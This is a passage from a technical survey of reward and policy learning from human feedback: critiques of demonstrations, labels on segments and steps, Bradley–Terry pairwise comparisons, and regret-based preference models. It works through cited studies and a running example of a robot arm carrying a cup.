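Showing the model more of the video could help it detect a weak grip, since the cup might sink slightly a second later. But if the footage includes the slip, the model may learn to infer a weak grip from every slip. It would then report a weak grip even when a passer-by had knocked the cup, and the program would overestimate how much the grip mattered.

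The program can reduce the harm by keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its best guess. If the model gives a 60% chance of a firm grip and a 40% chance of a weak one, the program can divide the critique between the two actions in those proportions. It can also leave out steps where the probabilities are nearly equal. Neither remedy works if the model assigns a high probability to the wrong action, so researchers should test the model on recordings of both failed and successful runs where the actions are known.

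## Learning from actions and segments labelled good or bad

After a program has attached "good" or "bad" labels to steps in the log, it needs a rule for using them to improve behaviour. Methods from 2007, 2010 and 2018 use very different rules. A bad label can stop a robot from reusing the demonstrations that led to a mistake, make a particular action less likely, or change the program's estimate of what the teacher wants.

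### Pushing away the examples behind a mistake

In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007) trained a simulated robot to intercept a ball. A hand-written control program demonstrated the task, and the robot stored each observation z_i with the action a_i that the program took. The robot then chose its actions with a 1-nearest-neighbour policy, which finds the stored observation closest to the current one and copies its action.

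The teacher then reviewed the robot's attempts and marked the stretches where it did badly. Because the learner knew which stored example had supplied the action at each step, it could trace a bad stretch back to the examples behind it. Each example has a penalty m_i, which starts at 1 and multiplies its distance from the robot's present observation z:

chosen example = argmin over i of m_i · d(z, z_i).

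For every step in a bad stretch, the learner increases the penalty of the example that supplied the action:

m_i ← m_i + κ / d(z, z_i),

where κ is a small positive constant. The example now counts as further away, so the robot copies it in fewer situations. Dividing by the distance protects an example that the robot used only because there was nothing closer.

Suppose the cup arm has two stored examples near its present observation, a weak grip at distance 0.4 and a firm grip at distance 0.5, and κ is 0.1. The arm copies the weak grip because it is nearer. If the teacher labels the weak grip bad, its penalty rises to 1 + 0.1/0.4 = 1.25, which makes its distance 0.5, equal to the firm grip's. A second bad label raises its distance to 0.6, and the arm switches to the firm grip. The teacher never said that a firm grip was right, and the arm chose it only because it was the next nearest example.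 If that example had also been a weak grip, the teacher would have had to reject it too. An arm that had never seen a firm grip could not learn one this way.

In tests, the critiques made the robot more successful and more efficient. Argall and colleagues argue that this arrangement suits people because they are better at judging a performance than at guessing what information an algorithm needs. The teacher doesn't have to know that the stored examples exist. But the evidence comes from one simulated task, and a robot with many sensors would need far more examples before the nearest one was a good guide to what it should do.

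### Labelling actions the agent did not take

In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) let teachers label actions that were available but not taken. Their agent controlled five soldiers against five enemies in Wargus, a strategy game. The battles were too fast for teachers to give live feedback or demonstrate good play, so they paused and scrolled through a recorded battle and marked any possible action of any soldier as good or bad. For the same moment in the battle, a teacher could mark "attack the strong enemy" as bad and "attack the wounded one" as good. On the cup recording, a teacher could mark the weak grip at step 40 as bad and a firm one as good.

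The agent alternated between these critique sessions and practice on its own, where the game rewarded it for damage inflicted and penalised it for damage received. To learn from both, it looked for policy parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = λ · U(θ) − (1 − λ) · L(θ).

U estimates the policy's average score from the practice battles, giving more weight to battles the policy would likely produce. L measures how far the policy disagrees with the critiques. The agent learns only from practice when λ = 1 and only from critiques when λ = 0. Judah and colleagues found that the best value varied widely between users, so their program tried 11 values from 0 to 1, played some battles with each resulting policy, and kept the policy that performed best.

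### The any-label loss

The difficulty in defining L is that users label only a few actions. If a user marks one attack as good, another unlabelled attack may be just as good. Judah and colleagues assume that in each state s the user has in mind a set O(s) of equally good actions, and that it doesn't matter which of them the agent picks. They call this *any-label learning*. The labels reveal only part of O(s), so the program gives each action a probability of belonging to it:

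- 1 − ε⁺ if the user labelled it good,
- ε⁻ if the user labelled it bad,
- δ if the user did not label it.

Here ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the rates at which users mislabel actions. Let π(c⁺) be the total probability that the policy gives to actions labelled good in a state, and π(c⁻) the total for those labelled bad. The chance that the agent picks an action from O(s) is then

δ + (1 − ε⁺ − δ) · π(c⁺) + (ε⁻ − δ) · π(c⁻),

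and the loss adds up the negative logarithm of this chance over all M states in the critique data:

L(θ) = −Σ log[δ + (1 − ε⁺ − δ) · π(c⁺) + (ε⁻ − δ) · π(c⁻)].

In their experiments, Judah and colleagues assumed no label noise (ε⁺ = ε⁻ = 0) and set δ to 0.5, so a good action counts as 1, a bad one as 0 and an unlabelled one as a half. Suppose that in one state the policy gives probability 0.2 to the good actions, 0.6 to the bad ones and 0.2 to the rest. The chance of picking an action from O(s) is

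0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3,

and the loss is −log 0.3 = 1.20, using natural logarithms. If training moves the policy to 0.7 on the good actions and 0.1 on the bad ones, the chance rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The minus sign matters here. The paper's simplified formula for this noise-free case leaves it out, and a program that minimised that version would learn to prefer the bad actions.

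A simpler loss, −log π(c⁺), would treat the actions labelled good as the complete list of good actions. For the improved policy above, it would give 0.36 instead of 0.22, because it treats unlabelled actions as certainly wrong. It would also provide no training signal in a state where the user had marked only a bad action, whereas the any-label loss would still lower that action's probability.

### Ten users in a strategy game

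Ten people who had never used the system, four of them without a background in computer science, each taught two agents. One agent learned for 30 minutes from critiques alone. The other also practised between critique sessions, for 60 minutes in total. The score was the winning side's remaining health points, counted as negative if the agent's side lost.

| Score reached | Critiques only | Critiques and practice |
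|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 50 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 80 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

(The 8 in the second row is the sum of the paper's counts for the two battle maps, but the paper gives the total as 6.) An agent that practised for 500 battles without critiques reached −7 on one map and 12 on the other. Nearly all users beat those scores in much less time.

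Users did no better when the agent also practised, although practice should have helped. Judah and colleagues attribute this partly to the wait during each practice session, which left users with nothing to do for three to seven minutes. Most users gave the critique-only agent nearly twice as many labels, apparently because they could see the effect of each critique almost at once. After some practice sessions, the agent also played badly and seemed to have ignored the user's earlier labels. This frustrated users, which probably made their later critiques worse.

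The comparison isn't clean. Each user taught the two agents on different maps, and the maps were not evenly shared between the two systems. But the explanation fits what happened when the researchers took users out of the loop. They reused the stored critiques of four participants, the best and the worst on each map, and let an agent practise for 100 battles with them:

| Participant | Labels given | Score without practice | Best score within 100 practice battles |
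|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, user 4 | 33 | 160 | 161 |
| Map 1, user 3 | 115 | −96 | 93 |
| Map 2, user 1 | 36 | 21 | 88 |
| Map 2, user 2 | 91 | 64 | 119 |

Practice alone gave −79 on the first map and −34 on the second after 100 battles. Combining critiques and practice therefore worked well when nobody had to wait. But these figures are for the best policy found so far, so they don't show the temporary drops in performance that annoyed the users.

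The number of labels did not reliably predict how well the agent played. Without practice, the agent trained on user 4's 33 labels won comfortably, while the one trained on user 3's 115 labels lost. User 3's score without practice fell from −86 to −130 when the program used three quarters of the labels instead of half. Some of the added labels were presumably wrong or hard to reconcile with the others, and practice made up for them.

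Judah and colleagues suggest that users in a real application could leave while the agent practises and return to review a new recording. Users would no longer have to wait, but the agent's new behaviour could still be an unpleasant surprise. A review tool could check each new policy against the user's earlier labels and warn of any conflicts.

### Working out what the teacher wants

Cui and Niekum use labels to infer a reward function, from which the program then calculates a policy. The advantage is that a reward function can apply in situations that no recording covered. The program keeps a belief, which gives a probability to each reward function R that the teacher might have in mind. For a single step, it assumes that

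Pr("good" | R) = exp(α · Q(s, a, R)) / Z,

Pr("bad" | R) = 1 − exp(α · Q(s, a, R)) / Z,

where Q(s, a, R) is the return to expect from action a if R is right, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the actions available in state s. The constant α reflects how far the program trusts the labels. When the teacher labels a segment, the program applies the formula to every step in it and multiplies the results together. It then raises the probability of reward functions that make the observed labels likely and lowers the others.

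Take two candidates for the cup arm. Under one, spilling is what matters, so the weak grip has a 10% chance of a "good" label. Under the other, the cup is fragile and gentle handling matters more, so the chance is 80%. The program starts out undecided. If the teacher then labels the weak grip "bad", that label has probability 0.9 under the first candidate and 0.2 under the second. The program's belief in the first therefore rises from 50% to

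0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

If two actions are equally good, the formula gives each at most a 50% chance of being labelled "good", although both should get that label. The any-label loss avoids this by allowing several actions to be good at once.

Bad labels also carry less information when there are many actions to choose from. If only one of ten movements is right, a bad label on one leaves nine candidates, while a good label identifies the right one. For this reason, Cui and Niekum expected a method to learn more from each round if people were asked for the correct action than if they were asked for critiques.

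### Choosing which trajectory to show

The program also decides what the teacher should see. For each step of a possible trajectory, it estimates how much the label would change its belief:

expected gain = Pr("good") · D(belief after "good" ‖ belief now) + Pr("bad") · D(belief after "bad" ‖ belief now).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Weighting by the two probabilities keeps the program from choosing a question just because one very unlikely answer would be surprising. In the cup example, the expected gain from asking about the weak grip is about 0.28 while the program is undecided. If it already assigned 99% probability to spilling being what mattered, the gain would be about 0.01, and another question would be a better use of the teacher's time.

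If a program picked the most informative action at every step, the robot might move back and forth for no visible reason, which people would find hard to judge. Cui and Niekum therefore sample reward functions from the current belief, work out the best behaviour for each, and choose among those trajectories, so that the robot is always pursuing a goal, even if it may be the wrong one. The program adds up the expected information gain along each trajectory. It discounts later steps by a factor of 0.9 per step because their estimates depend on guesses about how the teacher will label the earlier ones.

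This saves a lot of labelling. In random 8 × 8 grid worlds, a trajectory of eight actions needed only 2 cut points on average to give the program eight labels. The researchers compared this with a method in which the teacher gave the right action in the eight states where the program was most uncertain. Critiques did worse at first when the two methods were compared by rounds of questions, but slowly caught up. They did better for the same amount of effort, assuming that placing a cut takes the teacher as much effort as giving one correct action. That assumption seems to favour critiques, since the teacher also has to watch the trajectory and decide where to cut it.

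A simulated expert, not a person, did all the segmenting and labelling in these experiments. It had access to the true reward function and the best action in every state. The researchers added errors, with noise ratios of up to 40%, and found that lowering α helped the program learn despite them. They planned a later study with human users and a mobile robot.

The method is also slow, because the program has to re-estimate its belief for each possible label of each step in every candidate trajectory, and every estimate requires solving the task many times. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers a faster way to choose what to critique. The program looks for a starting state from which the robot's current policy might do badly, given the remaining uncertainty about the reward, and requests a critique of a run from there. It learned less from each critique than with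 the slower method, but this way of choosing took much less computing time and worked better than choosing at random.

### When one bad action gives the whole segment its label

Labelling a whole segment is quick because every step in it inherits the label. This is usually reasonable for "good" labels, since a person who approves of a segment probably approves of most of its steps. But people may call a segment "bad" because of one mistake. In the cup example, a bad label on steps 40 to 80 also marks 40 harmless carrying movements as bad.

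Under the 2007 rule, the program would penalise the stored examples behind all 41 steps. If one example supplied ten carrying movements in a row, it would get ten penalties, while the example behind the weak grip would get one. This does little harm if the next-nearest example makes the same movement, but if it makes a different one, the arm will start to carry the cup badly. Later successful runs will not correct this, because the rule only increases penalties.

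Judah and colleagues asked users to label individual actions, so the problem did not arise for them. To see what their loss would do with inherited labels, suppose a teacher reviews 1,000 runs, and marks steps 40 to 80 as bad if the cup slips and good if it doesn't. With the slip rates used earlier, 196 of the runs end in a slip. The correct carrying movement at step 60 therefore gets 804 good labels and 196 bad ones. If p is the probability that the policy gives to this movement, and the alternatives are unlabelled, the loss is

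−804 · log(0.5 + 0.5p) − 196 · log(0.5 − 0.5p),

which is lowest at p = (804 − 196)/1,000 ≈ 0.61. The arm would make the right movement only 61% of the time, although it was right in every run. At step 40, the same labels would teach the arm to use a firm grip about 97% of the time. So the program would learn the intended lesson about the grip, along with a false one about carrying.

Allowing for wrong labels solves the problem in this example. If the program sets both error rates, ε⁺ and ε⁻, to 0.2, the loss is lowest when the arm always makes the right carrying movement and always uses a firm grip. The 2010 formula already included these error rates, but the experiments left them at zero. Allowing for errors works here because good labels far outnumber bad ones. If the teacher reviewed only the failures, every carrying movement would be labelled bad, and the program would not learn the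 right one at any plausible error rate.

The method of Cui and Niekum would have the most trouble, since it treats each step's label as independent evidence. Suppose that under the true reward function each carrying movement has a 95% chance of a "good" label. A "bad" label on one of them then has probability 0.05, and on all forty

0.05⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵².

A mistaken reward function that rated four possible movements equally would give the same labels a probability of 0.75⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁵. After one careless critique, the program would therefore assign almost no probability to the true reward function. The simulated expert never made such a critique, because it judged each action separately and cut the trajectory wherever its judgement changed. Every step in a bad segment was therefore bad, unless the researchers added noise. Adding random errors does not test the effect of a careless critique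 either, because a person who labels a whole stretch "bad" makes forty errors in the same direction.

A more cautious formula would read "bad" as "at least one step was bad":

Pr(segment "bad" | R) = 1 − Π Pr(step "good" | R).

With a 10% chance of "good" for the weak grip and 95% for each carrying movement, this gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.99, so the critique agrees with the true reward function. However, a single critique no longer shows which step was bad. To find out, the program would need other runs or a teacher who divides the runs into shorter segments.

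### Finding the bad step inside a segment

Later work has tried both ways of recovering that information. In *PREDILECT* (2024), the teacher compares two segments and explains the choice in words. The program then uses measurements such as the robot's distance from people to look for the part of the segment that the explanation refers to. If the teacher complains that the robot came too close, the program finds where that distance was smallest and marks a short stretch around it as negative. It can mark other stretches as positive, so one segment can contain both.

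Given the comment "It held the cup too loosely", such a program would pick the moment when grip force was lowest. This works if the segment begins after the pick-up. If it begins earlier, the program would pick a moment before the arm had touched the cup.

*TraCeS* instead learns from many runs which steps contributed to a bad outcome. In its experiment with the simulated running robot, it trained a model to estimate how much each of a run's 150 steps contributed to a fall, rather than copying the annotator's verdict on the run to every step. The researchers switched off the robot's usual reward, so it learned only from this estimate. The robot completed more runs without falling than it did under two other methods trained on the same number of labels. A fall is easy to see and its causes come shortly before it, so the cup's four-second delay would be a harder test.

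### Segment labels on robots in 2026

Copying a segment's label to its steps is still common, but the labels increasingly come from models. *OGPO* (2026) divides each robot run into segments, each with a single goal, such as picking up an object. If the run succeeded, it labels every segment a success. If the run failed, a vision-language model looks at the first, middle and last images of each segment and judges whether the last image shows that the robot reached the goal. Each step then receives its segment's label.

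This narrows down where a run failed, but it classifies each segment by how it ends. The cup arm's pick-up would end with the cup in the gripper, so the model would classify it as a success despite the weak grip. The carrying segment would end with a slip, so the model would classify all of it as a failure, including the harmless movements.

Robot researchers also use bad labels differently from the earlier methods, often only to decide what to leave out of training. In Zhai and colleagues' system, the model that divides the robots' runs into segments learned from about 375,000 moments in robot videos where people had marked how far a task had progressed. The robot imitates only the stretches of progress and recovery, because the researchers found no reliable way to use bad actions as negative examples with their training method. Ignoring a bad action is safer than wrongly penalising a harmless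 one, but it doesn't directly teach the robot to avoid the mistake.

The researchers compared this with training on human takeovers alone, starting from the same policy and with the same number of takeovers. In the last round of training for each of four real tasks, robots that also learned from the selected stretches succeeded 80% to 95% of the time, and those trained on takeovers alone 60% to 70%. This shows that the robots' own runs contain useful material, but not how much the cutting helped, because the researchers didn't train a version on the same runs uncut. The cutting is meant to remove setbacks, but the model is much worse at ranking them than moments of progress, with average precision of 39% for setbacks and 96% for progress. Some of that gap is because setbacks are rarer.

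Shorter segments do not always give better training signals. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on successful runs labelled by speed, then asked for the fastest behaviour. One version used a label for each whole run, another used a label for each step based on the speed within eight steps either side, and a third used both.

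| Labels | Success on the Square task | Success on the Transport task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 84.3% | 13.3% |
| Window around each step | 48.0% | 3.7% |
| Both | 71.0% | 4.0% |

On Square, the robot trained on whole-run labels was also the fastest. Kang and colleagues compared each window only with others from a similar stage of the task, but they suggest that a local speed score still depends heavily on the stage, since a robot has to slow down to insert a part. A robot can also raise its local speed without getting closer to finishing. The labels were automatic measurements rather than human verdicts, and each version was trained only once, so the result is only suggestive. But a teacher who sees a clip without the rest of the run could similarly mark a careful insertion as bad because it looks slow. Kang and colleagues also tried adding failed runs as examples of low quality, which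 made performance worse.

### Marks from real teachers

In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) let people sort single trajectories into several classes of quality instead of only two, and trained a model to predict the class. They tested this with both simulated and human ratings.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants used such a scale to rate a fixed set of recorded segments. Some put only one segment in certain classes, so the program had almost no data for learning what those classes meant. Participants also often gave different ratings to segments that had earned about the same number of points in the simulator. Simulated raters, which rate by points, did not do this. The paper interprets the difference as a sign that people care about things the points don't measure, but inconsistent rating could produce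 the same pattern. Asking each person to rate some segments twice would help distinguish the two explanations. Agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones.

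## Learning from comparisons between short clips

To rate clips from 1 to 5, a teacher has to apply the same standard to every clip. It is easier to say which of two clips is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on these comparisons and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But each comparison provides little information, so a program has to combine hundreds of them to work out what the teacher wants.

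### From a choice to a reward

The reward model predicts a reward r̂ for every step in the log, and the program adds these up over a clip σ:

R̂(σ) = Σ r̂(o_t, a_t).

To turn the sums into a prediction of the teacher's choice, the program uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each competitor a positive strength θ, and the probability that the first beats the second is

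P(1 beats 2) = θ₁ / (θ₁ + θ₂).

Christiano and colleagues treat the two clips as competitors and set θ = exp(R̂), which is positive even when the summed reward is negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R̂₁) then gives

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂₁ − R̂₂))),

so only the difference between the two sums matters.

Take two clips of the cup-carrying arm, each 1.5 seconds or 15 steps long. In clip A the arm carries the cup steadily. In clip B it does the same, except that the cup slips at one step. Suppose the half-trained reward model gives 0.1 to each carrying step and −0.6 to the slip. Then R̂_A = 1.5 and R̂_B = 14 × 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.8, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is

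1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)) ≈ 0.67.

If the teacher chooses A, the loss is −log 0.67 = 0.40. If the teacher chooses B, it is 1.10. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total loss over all the comparisons,

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred)],

where μ is (1, 0) if the teacher chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie. The program discards pairs that the teacher marks "can't tell".

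People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction from P to 0.9P + 0.05. A mistaken answer about two clips whose sums differ by 10 then adds 3 to the loss instead of 10.

### How the verdict reaches the steps

The teacher prefers clip A but doesn't mention the slip in clip B. Because R̂ is a plain sum, training raises the reward of every step in A equally and lowers the reward of every step in B equally. It therefore lowers the slip's reward no more than the rewards of the carrying steps around it.

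The slip stands out only because the same reward model scores both clips. Let c be the reward of a carrying step and s the reward of a slip. The difference between the sums is

R̂_A − R̂_B = 15c − (14c + s) = c − s.

Fourteen carrying steps appear in both clips and cancel, so the program learns from the comparison only that carrying is better than slipping. If clip B also contained a sharp turn with reward t, the difference would be 2c − t − s, and the comparison would not show whether the turn or the slip made the clip worse. If the teacher then rated a clip with a turn but no slip equal to a steady one, t would equal c, and the slip must explain the first judgement. But if the arm always turned sharply when the cup slipped, no number of comparisons could show which of the two the teacher disliked. The cancelling is also only approximate in a neural network, which does not store one number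 for each kind of step.

The weak grip falls outside clip B, so the reward model can learn from the comparisons only that slips are bad. Reinforcement learning then has to trace the slips to the weak grip, as it did when the teacher marked only the slips.

Some things that matter to an engineer never affect the teacher's choice. For example, the robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used normally penalise large motor forces, but the researchers removed these penalties because a person watching the clips cannot see the forces.

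### Robots and Atari games

In the 2017 experiments, the agent practised, the program sent a person pairs of clips of the agent's recent behaviour to compare, and the reward model learned from the answers, all at the same time. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare a pair.

| | Simulated robotics | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
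| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |

On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as those of a program that always chose the clip with more reward. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, the human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that stood upright. But the researchers ran each robotics task only once with human feedback, and one of them supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks.

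The Atari results were more mixed. Agents improved substantially at most games but often fell short of agents trained on the game's score. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the score with the same kind of algorithm, because people rewarded progress towards passing a car as well as the pass itself. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

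People judged less than 1% of the agents' experience, and the reward model scored the rest. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps of training.

Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which they had no reward function. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so these results do not show how quickly someone else could have taught the same behaviours.

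When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time rose roughly in proportion to clip length. The program learned more from each comparison of longer clips but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this proportional rise had begun. When they cut the clips to single frames in the robotics tasks, the agents did much worse with the same number of comparisons.

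### When all the comparisons come first

In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using a program in place of the human teacher. The resulting agents did poorly. In Pong, a game like table tennis, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

The early clips showed only what a beginner does. A reward model trained on them can learn part of the goal, such as returning the ball, but has little evidence about the situations a better player creates. The agent then gets very good at the part the reward model has learned. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

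Recordings can still be used, since every comparison in the project was of recorded behaviour, but new ones are needed as the agent changes. In the normal robotics runs, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained agent, and the rest were collected at a gradually decreasing rate as the agent improved.

### A clip without its context

The two clips in a pair usually begin in different situations. One agent may already be winning and the other about to lose, and a teacher might prefer the first clip for that reason alone. The contractors were therefore told to choose the clip in which "better things happen", to consider only events they saw, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For Atari, the contractors first played each game for five minutes, because a short clip often does not show what a game is about.

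These instructions fit the formula, which adds up only the rewards inside the clip. But they may be hard to follow. If a clip of the cup arm ends just as the cup tips towards the floor, nothing has spilled yet, but few people would ignore the spill they expect.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips by regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

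regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)],

where V\* is again the best possible return from that moment on. The best behaviour has zero regret, however bad the situation in which it began. The choice formula stays the same, with negative regret in place of the summed reward.

One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall and the clip ends just before a crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape costs 1 point and a crash costs 10:

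| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Rewards during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible return from the end | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

Teachers who add up the rewards will prefer the first clip about 73% of the time, but those who judge by regret will almost never prefer it.

Judging clips by points and judging them by regret also give different results when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, while a safe action earns nothing. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9 points. A teacher who always chooses the clip with more points ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss in both cases, so the program could not learn whether to gamble even from unlimited comparisons. A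 teacher who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 points, even if it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to find the best policies. A teacher who compares points but makes some errors can also reveal the size of the prize, if errors are rarer when the difference in points is larger.

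### Which of the two people use

Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to see which model fits real choices. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties for driving. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

| Prediction | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
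|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is exp(−loss), a geometric average. The regret model fits better, though neither model predicts individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in points, people also tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

The regret model's advantage was largest with little data. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, programs that assumed regret learned near-optimal driving more often than those that assumed summed reward. With about 180 or more, both kinds always did. The researchers had already collected extra comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which otherwise did worse than random driving. But the participants had learned the scoring rules in advance and could see the whole grid. The regret model assumes that people can at least recognise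 the best possible behaviour, and someone judging an unfamiliar robot may not know what that is.

If people judge by regret but the program assumes they add up rewards, what does the reward model learn? *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) takes up this question. The regret of a step is the negative of its advantage A\*, measured against the best policy. The choice formula therefore becomes

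P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΣA\*₁ − ΣA\*₂))),

and a program that fits r̂ to it will learn A\* while treating it as a reward. Each prediction would then already include the action's long-term effects, much as TAMER assumes about a button press. The agent could simply take the action with the highest r̂.

Adding these predictions over an episode is riskier, because comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether the reward model adds a constant to every step. Knox and colleagues describe a game that subtracts 1 point per step until the agent reaches the goal. If the reward model is 2 points too high at every step, the agent receives 1 point per step and learns to avoid the goal. Christiano and colleagues' agents could not prolong an episode this way, because the researchers had removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour.

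The wording of the question can also affect what people compare. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another nine "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Compared with the answers of people asked which path they preferred, the first group's answers shifted significantly towards summed reward. The second group's answers shifted only slightly towards regret, and the change was not significant.

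Explicit training had a stronger effect in the same game, but only the training on summed reward carried over to a new game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Even in the new game, the regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the summed-reward model fitted trained people's answers. Asking about immediate outcomes can therefore bring answers closer to the usual formula, but it works against how people seem to judge.

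### Ties and "can't tell"

A "tie" answer trains the program to rate the two clips as equally good, because the loss is lowest when their sums are equal, whereas a "can't tell" answer has no effect on training. If a teacher answers "tie" because a weak and a firm grip look identical, the program learns that grip strength doesn't matter. Forcing the teacher to choose has the same effect on average, since the guesses will split evenly.

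The 2017 instructions for comparing clips of a simulated pendulum distinguished a tie from "can't tell". Contractors were to call two fallen pendulums a tie, and usually to answer "can't tell" if a pendulum was off the side of the screen. But if the other pendulum was visible and upright, they were to prefer it, which gave the agent an incentive to stay in view.

Recent studies handle close pairs in different ways. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of robot videos on each of two tasks and could not call a tie. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could call a tie, but the instructions discouraged it, and the interface showed each clip's total reward to help with doubtful pairs. Most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring clip in some pairs, because the robot in the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or took an indirect route.

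Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, collected 8,749 comparisons of robot videos from online workers, who could call a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. The researchers found that requiring an explanation made the answers more accurate. They used the answers to rank six robot policies, not to train them, and left ties out of the Bradley–Terry calculation, which can exaggerate the difference between two policies. If one policy wins 30 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 60, its estimated chance of winning is 75% without the ties and 60% if each tie counts as half a win.

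The most informative pairs may also be the hardest for people to judge. Christiano and colleagues selected pairs on which several reward models disagreed, although this made results worse on some tasks. In *CLARIFY*, people judging a simulated walking robot could answer only 53% of the pairs chosen mainly by disagreement, and 67% of their answers matched the true reward. When the program also selected for clips that were easy to tell apart, people answered 63% of the pairs, and 87% of their answers matched. The resulting robots had an average return of 421 instead of 266, though with only three runs per method.

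Automatic judges have the same difficulty. Kadokawa and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, compare videos of their four-legged robot. When they chose the pairs in the ordinary way, GPT-5 could not decide on nearly half of them, and only about 60% of its labels were right.

Many experiments still use simulated teachers, which use rules to imitate uncertainty. The one in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) declares a tie when two clips have similar returns and skips a pair when both returns are low. It also makes mistakes and gives more weight to the end of a clip. But these rules depend on the rewards, whereas a person may be unable to tell which clip is better because something is out of view.

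### When teachers disagree

For *R2S-Eval* (2026), the same three people compared 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings. All three agreed on 78.5% of the pairs in one setting and 80% in the other. Three people answering at random would all agree 25% of the time. If all the pairs were equally difficult, the observed rates would mean each person gave the more popular answer about 92% of the time. The instructions also asked them to judge from the videos how well the robot controlled its force, so they may sometimes have agreed on a wrong impression.

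The study used the majority's answer as the label, so a 2–1 vote counts as much as a unanimous one in training. Setting μ to (⅔, ⅓) for a 2–1 vote would keep the information that the clips were close. The loss is then lowest when the two sums differ by log 2, or about 0.69.

But a split vote can also mean that people want different things. Suppose half the teachers want the cup arm to be fast and the other half want it to be gentle. Over many comparisons of fast and gentle clips, the votes would split evenly, and a single reward model would learn to score the two kinds equally, although every teacher cares about the difference. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that mixed preferences like these may explain why its method, designed for one teacher, had trouble with comparisons from a crowd. Using a separate reward model for each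 teacher, as Ji and Chen did, would preserve both preferences, but each teacher would have to supply enough comparisons to train their own model.

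## Learning from marks and curves placed along a whole episode

Short clips of the same arm carrying a cup are fairly easy to compare, but long recordings of different jobs are not. Suppose that in one recording, a person tells an agent to put a toy duck on a shelf, but the agent gets it only as far as the right room. In another, a person asks how many chairs there are, and the agent wanders about before answering correctly. To say which recording is better, a teacher has to compare the jobs themselves as well as the agent's behaviour.

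In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team asked people to judge moments within a single episode. The team had considered giving the agent the same task twice from the same starting point, but this is hard to arrange outside a simulator, and two long interactions diverge even if they begin identically.

To see why this helps, suppose a teacher's score for moment t of episode i is

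score = b_i + a_i · p(t),

where p(t) is the progress so far, b_i depends on the job and the setting, and a_i is a positive number that reflects how much of the scale the teacher uses. The difference between two moments in the episode is

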